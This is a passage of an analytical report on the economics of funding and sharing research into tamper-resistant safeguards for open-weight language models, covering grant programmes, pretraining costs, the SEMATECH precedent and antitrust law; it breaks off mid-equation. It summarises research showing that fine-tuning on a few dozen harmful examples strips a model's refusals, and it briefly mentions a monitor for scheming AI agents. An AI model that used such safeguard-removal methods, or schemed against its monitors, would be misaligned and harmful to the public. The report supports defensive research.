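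Universal adoption would still have been worthwhile, because the joint benefit of 20 exceeds the combined cost of 10 for the research and 9 for applying it. The other four developers could pay the reluctant one 0.5 each, and all five would gain. A government could also make protection compulsory, though only for developers within its jurisdiction. Or further research could reduce the reluctant developer's cost from 5 to 3, so that it would gain by adopting the method. A fund that wants its results used should therefore try to keep costs low for the developers least inclined to adopt a method, and perhaps accept somewhat weaker protection in return.

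Even this example is optimistic, because each developer in it gains 4 from a lower risk of misuse. If nearly all of that benefit goes to the public instead, a developer might not think protection is worth a cost of 1, even when every rival has adopted it.

### How weak the weakest link is

However, a single unprotected release wouldn't remove all the benefit of safeguards on other models. In a correction to the 1983 paper, Hirshleifer (1985) described goods between the ordinary and weakest-link kinds, for which every contribution counts but the smallest count most. Adoption of safeguards is probably a good of this kind. Protection against accidental tampering helps a protected model's users even if other developers release unprotected models. And an unprotected model is of little use to an attacker if it isn't capable enough for the attack.

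The benefit of protecting a model therefore depends on how far it is ahead of the unprotected ones. Suppose Moonshot had protected Kimi K3.1 Pro perfectly and Amazon's Ergo had no protection. By Raschka's figures, Ergo is 84 days further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro is, so an attacker forced to use Ergo would lose at most 84 days of progress, and less if another unprotected model fell between the two. That delay would help defenders, but it is a modest benefit from perfectly protecting the best open model. New safeguards also can't hold back abilities that unprotected models already in circulation have.

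It is hard to tell how many developers have adopted such safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the documents released with ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025. The developers of six families mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, usually in a paragraph or less, and some of them were describing later stages of training rather than pretraining. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of tampering.

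Casper and colleagues note that developers may do more than they report, and the survey is from October 2025, before the current generation of models. But failing to report safeguards also does harm if developers decide whether to adopt them based on what they expect others to do. A company that would filter its data if its rivals did can't tell whether they have.

### What a firm can gain for itself

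Casper and colleagues largely agree with the assumption made so far, that a developer gains little from its own safeguards. They call private incentives to develop robust safeguards for the most advanced open models "currently limited". They think the work is unattractive to individual researchers too, because it is risky and even a successful safeguard will resist only some attacks. Some major developers make the work harder by placing legal or technical obstacles before outsiders who test their models in good faith. Casper and colleagues describe the science of managing the risks of open models as a collective good that will take collective effort, chiefly open research, shared tests and frank reporting.

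A company might still invest in safeguards to avoid lawsuits. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers already have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a company might be liable for the results if criminals can easily adapt its model. This incentive should grow as safeguards improve, because it is hard to justify leaving out a cheap, well-known precaution. But the threat of lawsuits encourages developers to adopt existing methods much more than to invent new ones. A company might even prefer that nobody find a good method, since it would then have to use it.

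Liability also requires a victim to trace the harm to a particular model, which may be nearly impossible if the attacker ran a modified copy offline. Courts would also need to know what counts as adequate care. In Varian's weakest-link model, liability works if there is a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay. Making one party compensate another for every failure doesn't work, because a party that is sure of compensation has no reason to be careful. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for releasing open models in July 2025.

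Reputation is a weaker motive. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that a company that releases risky models could lose its users' trust, and that this might matter more in the long run than short-term competition, but it says evidence on these effects is scarce. It also says that firms tend to underinvest in safety in highly competitive markets with large fixed costs and strong network effects, which describes the market for general AI models. If somebody used an open model in a serious attack, the public might well blame open models in general. Careful developers would then suffer for a careless one's release, which would make the industry's reputation another public good.

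Some customers will pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products based on it. Competition generally pushes the sellers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its investment. A developer that gives its weights away presumably receives an even smaller share, since many of the firms that benefit pay it nothing.

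Customers also want only some kinds of safety, so their demand could support research on accidental tampering while doing little about deliberate misuse. A bank, for example, has good reason to pay for a model that stays polite after fine-tuning, but no special reason to pay for one that knows nothing about pathogens.

A developer might instead recover the cost from something it can charge for, such as running the model for customers on its own servers. British ports once paid for lighthouses this way, by charging ships that docked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the weakness of such schemes with a shopping centre that offers free parking. A competitor can open next door without a car park, let its customers use the existing one, and charge less. Similarly, if a protected model's weights are open, another company can usually download it and run it for customers more cheaply,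 because it paid nothing towards the research.

Permission to release a model seems to be the incentive most likely to get research funded. Suppose a company wants to publish a model's weights, but a regulator or its own safety policy prevents it. A safeguard that made release permissible could be worth a great deal to the company, apart from any benefit to the public. There are faint signs of such pressure. OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become under fine-tuning before deciding to release it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, though Özcan and colleagues stress that the code is voluntary. Companies that can already release whatever they like gain nothing from permission, and they are the most likely to be the weakest link.

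If one of the five developers valued permission to release at more than 10, it would fund the whole programme itself, as Olson expected of a member with a lot at stake. But it might keep the method secret, because being the only company allowed to release a very capable open model is worth more than being one of five. A regulator could require publication before accepting the safeguard, but the developer would then be willing to spend less on it.

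## Who pays for the research now

Four of the largest AI developers already fund safety research jointly, and at least two funders have said they want to support work on tamper resistance. But little money can be traced to tamper-resistant safeguards in particular, and most of the grants on offer are too small to repeat the field's best experiment, let alone extend it to larger models.

### The AI Safety Fund

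The AI Safety Fund is the nearest thing to a joint fund for this research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, it began in October 2023 with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, three foundations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum is a non-profit that the four companies founded to work on the safety of advanced AI. It has run the fund itself since June 2025, when the fund's first administrator announced that it was shutting down its own operations.

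The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts the fund at $12 million. It doesn't break this down by contributor, but the philanthropies paid part of it, so the four companies must have paid less than $3 million each on average. Amazon and Meta, which have both released open-weight models, have since joined the Forum, but neither is on its list of the fund's supporters.

The fund's first round went to researchers it had approached itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024), the grants were meant to improve tests of what advanced models can do. Twelve recipients shared $4 million. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, produced 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus experiments, and Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Tests like these don't protect a model, though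 they help a developer decide whether it needs protecting.

The next round of funding included tamper resistance. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity proposals published that November, listed six topics. Four concerned measuring how much models could help someone make a biological weapon. The other two concerned safeguards, namely tamper resistance for open-weight models and unlearning that withstands fine-tuning. The fund offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project, for up to a year, and planned to support eight to ten projects across this call and a parallel one on cybersecurity.

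The call reflected what researchers knew at the time. Under tamper resistance, it cited only the paper that introduced TAR, and it didn't mention filtering pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues published their results on filtering later in 2025, after the deadline for proposals. Projects also had to focus on "frontier" models, which the Forum defines as those that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The best open-weight models probably meet that definition, but small models trained from scratch for an experiment do not. The fund may have interpreted this rule loosely, since TAR had been tested on a model with only 8 billion weights.

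In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who shared over $5.2 million, or about $470,000 each on average. They were selected from more than 100 proposals submitted to these two calls and to others on AI agents and synthetic content.

The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which would leave up to $2.8 million of the $12 million. The amount left may be smaller, because the fund has allocated more than $10 million according to the annual report's opening letter. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks". Tamper resistance could qualify, though the announcement doesn't specify the bottlenecks.

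### What the second round paid for

None of the 11 project titles mentions tamper resistance, unlearning or open-weight models. Seven describe tests, such as SecureBio's evaluations of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. The other projects include a monitor for scheming AI agents and a detector for disguised biological threats.

A title is weak evidence of what a project contains. Faculty AI's "Automated Red-Teaming for Biosecurity Risks" could include attacks on a model's weights, for example. The list also doesn't show why tamper resistance is missing. The fund may have received no good proposals on the subject, or it may have received some and chosen others. A larger fund would help immediately if reviewers turned good proposals away, but if good proposals are scarce, the money would be hard to spend well until more researchers enter the field.

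The closest title is "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models", from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), which FAR.AI published in July 2025, covers a closely similar subject. It measured how much more dangerous a model becomes once someone removes its safeguards. The link is only a guess from the wording, and the toolkit came out months before the Forum announced the grant, so the money may have gone to later work.

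Dombrowski and colleagues estimated a model's danger by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it complies with by its score on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge. A model that complies with 90% of the requests and gets 80% of the questions right would score 0.72. They calculated this for Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, before and after removing the safeguards. One way they removed the safeguards was to fine-tune a model on just 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers.

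Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons, while the models modified to remove their safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed how much knowledge the models contained. Larger models contained more, so the gap between the original and modified models grew with size.

This is a good argument for paying for better safeguards, but it isn't research on building them. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only models with ordinary safety training, and said they hoped the toolkit would encourage others to develop and test tamper-resistant safeguards. Hossain and colleagues have since included the toolkit among the tests in TamperBench.

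### Other grant programmes

The other funder to name tamper resistance is Thinking Machines, a developer of open models. In August 2026, shortly after releasing two open-weight models, it offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*). It suggested directions including safety training that survives later fine-tuning and classifiers that can find hazardous text in very large datasets. It is also interested in negative results, which are useful because early claims in this field have often failed under stronger attacks. It gave no total for the programme.

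Credits for a fine-tuning service can't be used for salaries or for pretraining a model. They are therefore better suited to research on safeguards added after pretraining, which have done worst so far, than to tests of whether filtering pretraining data works. They could still pay for training the classifier used for filtering, or for attacks on existing safeguards.

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has much more money but broader aims. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) set aside about $40 million over five months, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Of the call's 21 research areas, the closest to tamper resistance was "robust unlearning", which was not among the eight marked as favourites. The call was mainly about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, whereas tamper resistance is mainly about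 people misusing AI.

A later call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), is closer in purpose. The funder's biosecurity team expected to give out more than $100 million during the year, though that sum also has to cover protective masks, air disinfection, policy work and training. For AI, the team wanted rigorous tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards against misuse. Its examples included measuring how quickly open-weight models are catching up on skills relevant to biological weapons. A proposal on tamper resistance would have fitted well, but the team didn't ask for one.

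Governments have contributed too. The U.S. Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* (2026) offered $4 million, probably divided among three projects, for safeguards against the misuse of chemical and biological AI models. Applications closed on 21 July 2026, and only American organisations could lead a project. A safeguard inside such a model has to resist tampering to be of much use if the model's weights are public, but the public listing doesn't mention this.

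The UK AI Security Institute and its partners have raised £27 million for the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this. The four companies' average contribution to the AI Safety Fund must have been well below that. The project has received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and announced 60 grants.

| Programme | Total | Connection to tamper resistance |
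|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | $12 million | Named in one call; in none of the 11 latest titles |
| Thinking Machines | Not published | Named |
| Open Philanthropy, AI safety, 2025 | About $40 million | "Robust unlearning", one of 21 areas |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity, 2026 | Over $100 million | Would fit, but not named |
| U.S. Department of State | $4 million | Would fit, but not named in the listing |
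| Alignment Project | £27 million | Alignment research in general |

The table shows a good deal of money for AI safety. Most of it clearly goes to work other than tamper resistance, though the table doesn't show how much tamper resistance receives.

### The support behind three papers

Lists of grants also miss much of the support for the best-known work. In their acknowledgements, researchers credit small grants, borrowed computers, and salaries from universities or public bodies.

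Seven of the ten people who wrote *Deep Ignorance* listed the UK AI Security Institute as an affiliation, so the British government presumably paid for much of their time. The other three were at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. O'Brien and colleagues developed their filters on chips that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, had donated to EleutherAI. They ran their attacks on Isambard, a computing cluster for which they thank a group of British universities and the Met Office. They did all the pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract, but they don't say in the acknowledgements who paid for it. A Cambridge fellowship partly supported O'Brien.

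Support for TamperBench came from even more sources. Hossain and colleagues ran their experiments on computers owned by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They also thank a Canadian research council, an endowed chair at the University of Waterloo, Coefficient Giving, the German research ministry, the province of Ontario and the companies that sponsor Toronto's Vector Institute. They don't say how much each one gave.

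TAR had a similar mix of backers. Tamirisa did part of the work as an intern at the Center for AI Safety, which provided computing. Tamirisa and colleagues also used university clusters that the US National Science Foundation helps fund.

Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor TamperBench lists the AI Safety Fund in its acknowledgements. The fund may have supported TamperBench indirectly, since it gives money to FAR.AI, where three of the TamperBench researchers worked.

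This mix of funding has produced good papers, but it is a poor way to pay for maintaining filters and tests. Professors' salaries support whatever research interests them, and a donated computing cluster may be needed for other work next year.

### Why there is no total

Nobody has published a figure for how much the world spends on tamper-resistant safeguards. Adding up funding announcements wouldn't give one, partly because the same dollar can appear in several of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that funders committed this sum to FAR.AI during 2025. They included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, which itself receives money from Schmidt Sciences. FAR.AI also makes grants to other researchers, using $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grantmaking* page.

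FAR.AI's $30 million has to cover much more than tamper resistance. The organization plans to expand its research staff from 15 to more than 30, open a policy division, train fellows and hold more workshops. It doesn't say how much will go to safeguards for open models.

Developers don't usually publish what they spend on safeguards, and a company could be doing a lot of filtering research that it regards as a trade secret. The announced sums therefore don't indicate total spending, though they better reflect spending on research that everyone can use.

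Even a reliable total wouldn't show whether the field is underfunded. By Samuelson's condition, spending is too low if another project's total benefit to everyone would exceed its cost. A small field with few good ideas might already have enough money. It is more useful to ask whether there is a particular experiment worth doing that current grants can't pay for.

### What a pretraining experiment costs

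One such experiment would test whether filtering becomes harder to undo in models much larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. It would require pretraining the larger models, ideally in pairs, one with the filter and one without.

O'Brien and colleagues estimated the arithmetic in one of their training runs as

operations = 8.32 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²² operations. This occupied 128 Nvidia H100 chips for about five days, or about 15,600 chip-hours. Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of the cost of attacking a model implied a rental price of about $5 an hour for a slightly newer chip. At that price, one training run would cost about $78,000, and the whole $476,000 contract would pay for six runs.

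The average grant in the AI Safety Fund's second round would not quite have covered that contract, even if none of it went to salaries. The largest grant in the fund's biosecurity call, $600,000, would have covered it and left $124,000 for a year of staff time. One of Thinking Machines' awards would cover about a tenth of the contract, even if researchers could spend it on pretraining.

Larger models quickly make this worse. The table assumes the same price and efficiency as before.

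| Experiment | One model | A filtered and an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion weights, 550 billion tokens | $78,000 | $156,000 |
| 69 billion weights, 550 billion tokens | $780,000 | $1.6 million |
| 69 billion weights, 5.5 trillion tokens | $7.8 million | $15.6 million |

The second row shows the cheapest serious test of whether the results hold at ten times the model size, and it costs more than twice the biosecurity call's largest grant. The test in the last row is more realistic, because developers usually train larger models on more text, but it costs more than the entire AI Safety Fund. These figures are rough, and a bulk discount could lower them a good deal. Once salaries are included, though, even the test in the second row would need a very large discount to fit within a typical grant.

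Of the programmes above with a stated limit, only Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and the State Department's could have funded a $1.6 million project. Both have closed, and neither named tamper resistance. Existing grants can easily cover cheaper research, such as training a model with a billion weights or attacking one that somebody else has released, which may be one reason why so much of the evidence comes from small models.

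A developer that is about to pretrain a large model anyway could produce some of this evidence for far less than a charity would spend on a whole training run. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run used 80 chips for about a day and a half, which would cost roughly $14,000 at the same price. That is nearly a fifth of the chip time of one of their training runs, even though filtering needs less than 1% of the arithmetic, presumably because the chips were idle for much of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained on the same text, filtering would take about 2% of the chip time of training. The developer would probably not train an unfiltered version for comparison, but it could let outsiders attack the filtered model and publish how long the protection lasted.

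## Which research rivals are willing to share

A developer that filters its training data and lets outsiders attack the resulting model learns things its competitors would like to know. Firms share such findings when they expect to compete on something else, and this kind of research is called precompetitive. Most tools for building and testing tamper-resistant safeguards are precompetitive. The field most needs results from the largest models, but these usually aren't precompetitive until the developer has released the model.

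### What makes research precompetitive

Research is precompetitive for a group of firms if each of them would rather pool its results than keep its own and do without the others'. A firm will share if

S + R > L

where S is what it saves by splitting the cost of the work, R is what the other firms' results are worth to it, and L is the profit it loses because rivals now have its results too. Suppose that pooling work on filters saves a developer $2 million and brings it results worth another $1 million. It should share if it expects to lose less than $3 million of business to rivals with better filters. L can be much larger for one firm than for another, so a subject may be precompetitive for most of an industry and still have one important company refusing to take part.

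Precompetitive research is not the same as basic research, which aims at understanding without a particular use in mind, or non-commercial research, from which nobody expects to profit. A laboratory may well hide a basic discovery about how models learn if it would help a rival train a better one. Chipmakers have shared research that was close to use in manufacturing and worth a great deal of money.

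They haven't always shared the same things. Chipmakers build chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, and a larger wafer holds more chips but needs new machines. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) describes how a single company used to lead each change of wafer size. Intel led the move to 150 mm wafers and IBM the move to 200 mm, and each subsidised new machines and guaranteed to buy them in return for getting them first. People at both companies later said this had cost more than it was worth. Intel took two years longer than expected to reach full production in its first 150 mm factory.

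Developing the tools for 300 mm wafers was likely to cost over $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for 200 mm. This time no company wanted to lead alone. By 1996, more than 20 manufacturers, which together made most of the world's chips, had formed two consortia to manage the change. They agreed, for example, to accept only two designs for the carriers that hold wafers, down from ten in the previous generation. S had risen, and L had fallen because being first no longer seemed much of an advantage.

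Experiments on data filtering are becoming more expensive as models grow. That strengthens the case for sharing them, but only if the results don't reveal too much else.

### SEMATECH's change of programme

American chipmakers learned which research they were willing to share by first choosing the wrong kind. In the mid-1980s, Japanese companies overtook them in memory chips, and many people in both countries partly credited a joint research project supported by the Japanese government. In 1987, the Defense Science Board, which advises the American military, reported that the decline of American chipmakers could threaten national security. SEMATECH, the chipmakers' research consortium, began that year with 13 members and had 14 by 1988 (Flamm and Wang 2003, *SEMATECH Revisited*). The Defense Department paid half of its $200 million annual budget.

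The members paid the other half through dues. Under the original rules, each owed 1% of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, which was 15% of the private contribution. A company with $500 million in chip revenue would have paid $5 million, while one with $3 billion would have paid $15 million, or 0.5%. Flamm and Wang could not find a public record of what the members actually paid.

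*The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987) described the plan to Congress before it had decided whether to contribute. SEMATECH would develop better manufacturing techniques, prove them on a pilot production line, and then adapt them for a wide variety of chips, leaving full-scale production to its members. The organisers hoped for about $250 million a year over six years, somewhat more than the consortium got.

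Manufacturing looked like a sensible choice because American companies had fallen behind in it. Webre also thought they were spending too little on it, because rivals could copy improvements fairly easily and a new chip design promised a better return. Chipmakers spent only $200 million to $300 million a year on manufacturing research, and the companies that made their machines spent another $500 million.

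But in its second year, SEMATECH turned away from joint work on manufacturing processes. Ham and colleagues say this was mainly because members were reluctant to show each other process technologies critical to their success in the market. Webre's own argument helps explain this. If rivals can easily copy an improvement, its owner has a lot to lose by showing it to them. Ease of copying made the research a good candidate for a subsidy, but it also made L large, so rivals may be unwilling to work together on a subject even when it is underfunded.

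SEMATECH moved to projects with equipment and materials suppliers. The members bought machines from many of the same suppliers, so they lost little by helping to improve a machine that their rivals could buy anyway. Each member kept its knowledge of how to use the machine, which was valuable because making a chip took more than a hundred steps, and engineers had often mastered them by trial and error in ways that were hard to repeat in another factory.

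The suppliers, who sold the machines, feared that the new programme would leak details of their designs to competitors. SEMATECH responded by moving most equipment projects from its own building to the suppliers' sites, and the suppliers generally owned the resulting patents and designs. Research that was precompetitive for the chipmakers could therefore be highly competitive for their suppliers.

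In 1992, SEMATECH adopted a new long-range plan that put more emphasis on introducing new technologies faster and making factory systems work together. Three members left that year. Federal funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996, but Flamm and Wang report that the members then paid more than before. This is good evidence that they valued the research, though a consortium can be useful to its members without doing much for anyone else. SEMATECH had turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988, but by 1999 it had reorganised as International SEMATECH, and a few years later five of its 13 members were foreign companies.

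### What drug companies share

Drug companies compete on compounds, the chemicals they patent and sell, so they are more willing to share research on targets, the molecules in the body that drugs act on. The Structural Genomics Consortium, for example, publishes the shapes of proteins that might be targets. Many compounds can act on the same protein, so a company that knows the protein's shape still has to find its own drug.

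Companies also cooperate on biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or of a drug's effects, such as a substance in the blood that indicates kidney damage. A company can gain directly from its rivals' participation, because a regulator is more likely to accept a new biomarker if several companies have tested it on different drugs. A biomarker can't help a company sell its drug sooner unless the regulator trusts it.

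Toxicity data, which record how compounds harmed animals or people, are harder to share. Sharing them can save other companies from repeating a failure, but the structure of a failed compound may reveal what its owner is working on. Companies can avoid this by sharing data from abandoned projects or by leaving out the structures. A company also has good reason to keep quiet about a protein that it alone believes in as a drug target, but it has much less to lose once several others are working on the same protein.

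In both industries, companies are fairly willing to share the things they all buy or use for measurement, but much less willing to share how they make their products.

### Sorting the work on tamper resistance

AI developers mainly compete on how capable, fast and cheap their models are, so a developer loses little business when a rival gets a better safeguard. The greater risk is that the rival will learn something else from the research. The table gives a rough estimate of how willing rivals are to share five kinds of research output.

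| Output | What a rival could learn | Would a developer share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-data classifier | How to recognise dangerous text | Usually |
| Test suite | How to attack and score a model | Usually |
| Small reference model | Little, if it uses public data | Yes |
| Training recipe | How to build a better competing model | Only the parts about safeguards |
| Results on an unreleased model | How good the model is and how soon it may appear | After release |

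A classifier runs before training, and sharing it reveals nothing about the documents a developer uses it on. A consortium could keep it away from attackers by giving it only to developers it has checked. A company that sells models to biologists may be less willing to share, because a classifier that removes the dangerous material and keeps nearly all the useful biology would improve its product. The company might share an ordinary version and keep the refined one.

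Test suites have a close parallel in chipmaking. SEMATECH had a standard method for calculating the cost of owning a machine, which the American-based consortium for 300 mm wafers used to set guidelines on cost and performance. A standard method for calculating the cost of removing a safeguard would be similarly useful, and developers could help write it without losing customers. A developer may be happy to contribute attacks to a shared test but much less happy for everyone to see how badly its own model scored.

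Companies that test models commercially are in a similar position to SEMATECH's suppliers. They sell their attacks and test questions, so the best companies may not join a consortium that expects them to share these for free.

A reference model is one that researchers train for experiments and let anyone attack. It resembles the pilot line in SEMATECH's original plan, which was meant for proving techniques, while the members handled production. O'Brien and colleagues' models with 6.9 billion weights already serve this purpose and are too weak to take many customers from anyone. A consortium could train larger models from public data and a published recipe. They would have to be much weaker than the best commercial models so that members weren't funding a competitor.

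Training recipes are the closest thing in AI to the chipmakers' process technology. They include the mixture and order of the training data and many settings that developers have found by expensive trial and error. Some safeguards would require a developer to reveal more of the recipe than others. Data filtering is a separate step before training, so a developer can explain its filter without explaining the rest of the recipe.

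DETER is harder to separate because it works during training. A developer using it in a much larger model might need a different ratio of reversed to ordinary steps, and other developers could learn little from that ratio without knowing how the rest of the training was set up. The same is probably true of TAR. Rivals may therefore find it easier to cooperate on filtering than on DETER or TAR, which could turn out to be stronger. One solution would be to develop these two methods on reference models and let each developer adapt them in private, much as chipmakers bought the same machines and ran them in their own ways.

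Results on unreleased models would be the most informative, since no outsider has filtered the training data of a very large model. But rivals could also learn from them how capable the model is and when to expect it. For an open-weight model, this stays secret only until release, when anyone can download the model and attack it. The developer therefore reveals little by publishing its own test results at release, though it may still want to hide experiments that failed. A closed developer can keep its results secret for much longer, because its rivals never get the weights.

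What rivals are willing to share could change here too. If regulators required a working safeguard before very capable models could be released, L would rise sharply for the safeguard itself. Developers are probably most willing to share this research now, while it earns them little.

### The 1984 Act on joint research

Antitrust law limits what rivals may agree on, even if they want to work together. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning that no one has to prove they did harm. Courts judge other agreements by their effects on competition, under the "rule of reason". A plaintiff who wins a private antitrust case can normally collect three times the damage suffered, so even a small risk of losing may deter a company from cooperating.

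Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to make joint research less risky. Under the U.S. Code, a court may not treat a research joint venture as automatically illegal, whether or not it is registered, and must consider all the relevant effects on competition, including competition in research. Members who register their venture with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are liable only for actual damages. If a registered venture caused $10 million in damage, it would owe $10 million plus any interest, while an unregistered one could owe $30 million.

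In 1993, Congress extended the Act to joint production. This could matter if the members wanted to run a filtering service together or train a shared model for public use, though an ordinary research programme on safeguards wouldn't need it. The Act's rule of reason now also covers organisations that develop technical standards, and those standards could include a test for tamper resistance.

The Act does not give companies immunity. They can still lose antitrust cases under the rule of reason, and the U.S. Code's *Title 15, Chapter 69* excludes agreements to divide markets or set prices from its protection. Companies still found the arrangement useful. Ham and colleagues report that companies had registered over 575 consortia by the end of 1995.

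A consortium for safeguards research should fit the Act well, because it would have a contract, a budget and a programme that its members agreed on months in advance. Four large developers have also jointly funded research through the AI Safety Fund since 2023 without a special exemption.

### Antitrust and AI in 2026

People who want AI companies to cooperate more on security are less comfortable with antitrust law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (August 2026) calls antitrust fears a central reason why developers don't work together on the risks from their models. It cites testimony from Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's.

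The companies' lawyers are cautious for several reasons. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. Just Security also says that registration under the 1984 Act will generally not be available, because researchers who discover a new threat need to contact their counterparts at other companies quickly, without first drawing up a formal contract.

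These are serious obstacles to urgent and informal cooperation. They matter much less for a research programme that will run for years, since its members can spend a few months registering it or waiting for an opinion. The article's writers also helped develop the legislation they recommend. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may discourage cooperation too, and a company that doesn't want to help its rivals may use antitrust law as an excuse.

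The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill introduced in July, would exempt some of this cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information, software, data and staff to address listed risks, including AI that substantially helps someone make a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose.

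Joint work on filtering hazardous biology would probably qualify. Work on accidental tampering might not, because the bill's list doesn't include cases like a customer service model that becomes abusive after fine-tuning. The list does include the theft or weaponisation of AI by hostile countries, including China, so the bill's sponsors were presumably not thinking of joint research with the Chinese companies that release the most capable open models.

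The politics became harder in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development together and for an antitrust exemption to allow it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Within days, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to the Associated Press (*Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal AI Slowdown Agreement*, 2026).

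In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be useful. The Chamber is a business lobby, but the experts didn't always favour giving companies more freedom. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

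Nearly all of this argument is about companies agreeing to do less, whereas joint research on safeguards is much closer to the kind of agreement Congress had in mind in 1984. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than people might assume from the debate over exemptions.

The law becomes a bigger problem when a consortium turns from discovering a safeguard to getting everyone to use it. Members could solve the weakest-link problem by promising one another not to release any capable model without the safeguard, but that promise would limit what they offer their customers. The Senate bill would allow it if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. Without the bill, a voluntary standard would probably be safer legally, but it would give developers less assurance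 that their rivals would follow it.

New guidelines could make some of this clearer. The agencies asked for comments in February 2026 and were still working on a replacement for the guidelines from 2000 in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the agencies to declare some kinds of cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity lawful in advance, and the Mercatus Center asked for more certainty about research joint ventures and the coordination of safety tests. Guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs or settle claims under state law, but developers could learn from them how to exchange results on unreleased models. Those results are valuable for research on safeguards and also reveal a good deal about each company's next product.

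## Free riding when rivals research together

Rivals that are willing and legally able to share research may still do less research than before. In a joint programme, each firm has a reason to spend more because it can take account of what its results are worth to the others. But it can also stop paying for work that another firm is doing anyway, and it has less reason to fear falling behind. Whether the firms do more or less research depends largely on spillovers, the part of a firm's results that other firms get without paying.

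Spillovers can be large. In *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, Katz and Ordover (1990) cite estimates for 1981 that research by American makers of chemicals and non-electrical machinery returned about twice as much to society as to the firms that paid for it. For scientific instruments, the ratio was about ten to one.

### Two firms and a spillover

The standard model of the problem comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − bQ, where Q is the total they produce, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how much the price falls with each extra unit. Before any research, a unit costs A to make. If the firms do amounts of research x₁ and x₂, the first firm's cost per unit becomes

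A − x₁ − βx₂

Here β is the spillover, the share (between 0 and 1) of the second firm's result that also lowers the first firm's costs. An amount of research x costs γx²/2, so doubling the research quadruples its cost, and a higher γ makes any amount of research more expensive.

The firms first choose their research and then compete by choosing how much to produce. At that second step, the first firm's output is

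q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The last term gives the effect of the rival's research. That research lowers the rival's costs, which takes customers from the first firm, but the spillover lowers the first firm's costs too. The two effects cancel when β is one half. The first firm loses from its rival's research when β is lower and gains when it is higher.

If each firm chooses the research that maximises its own profit, both choose

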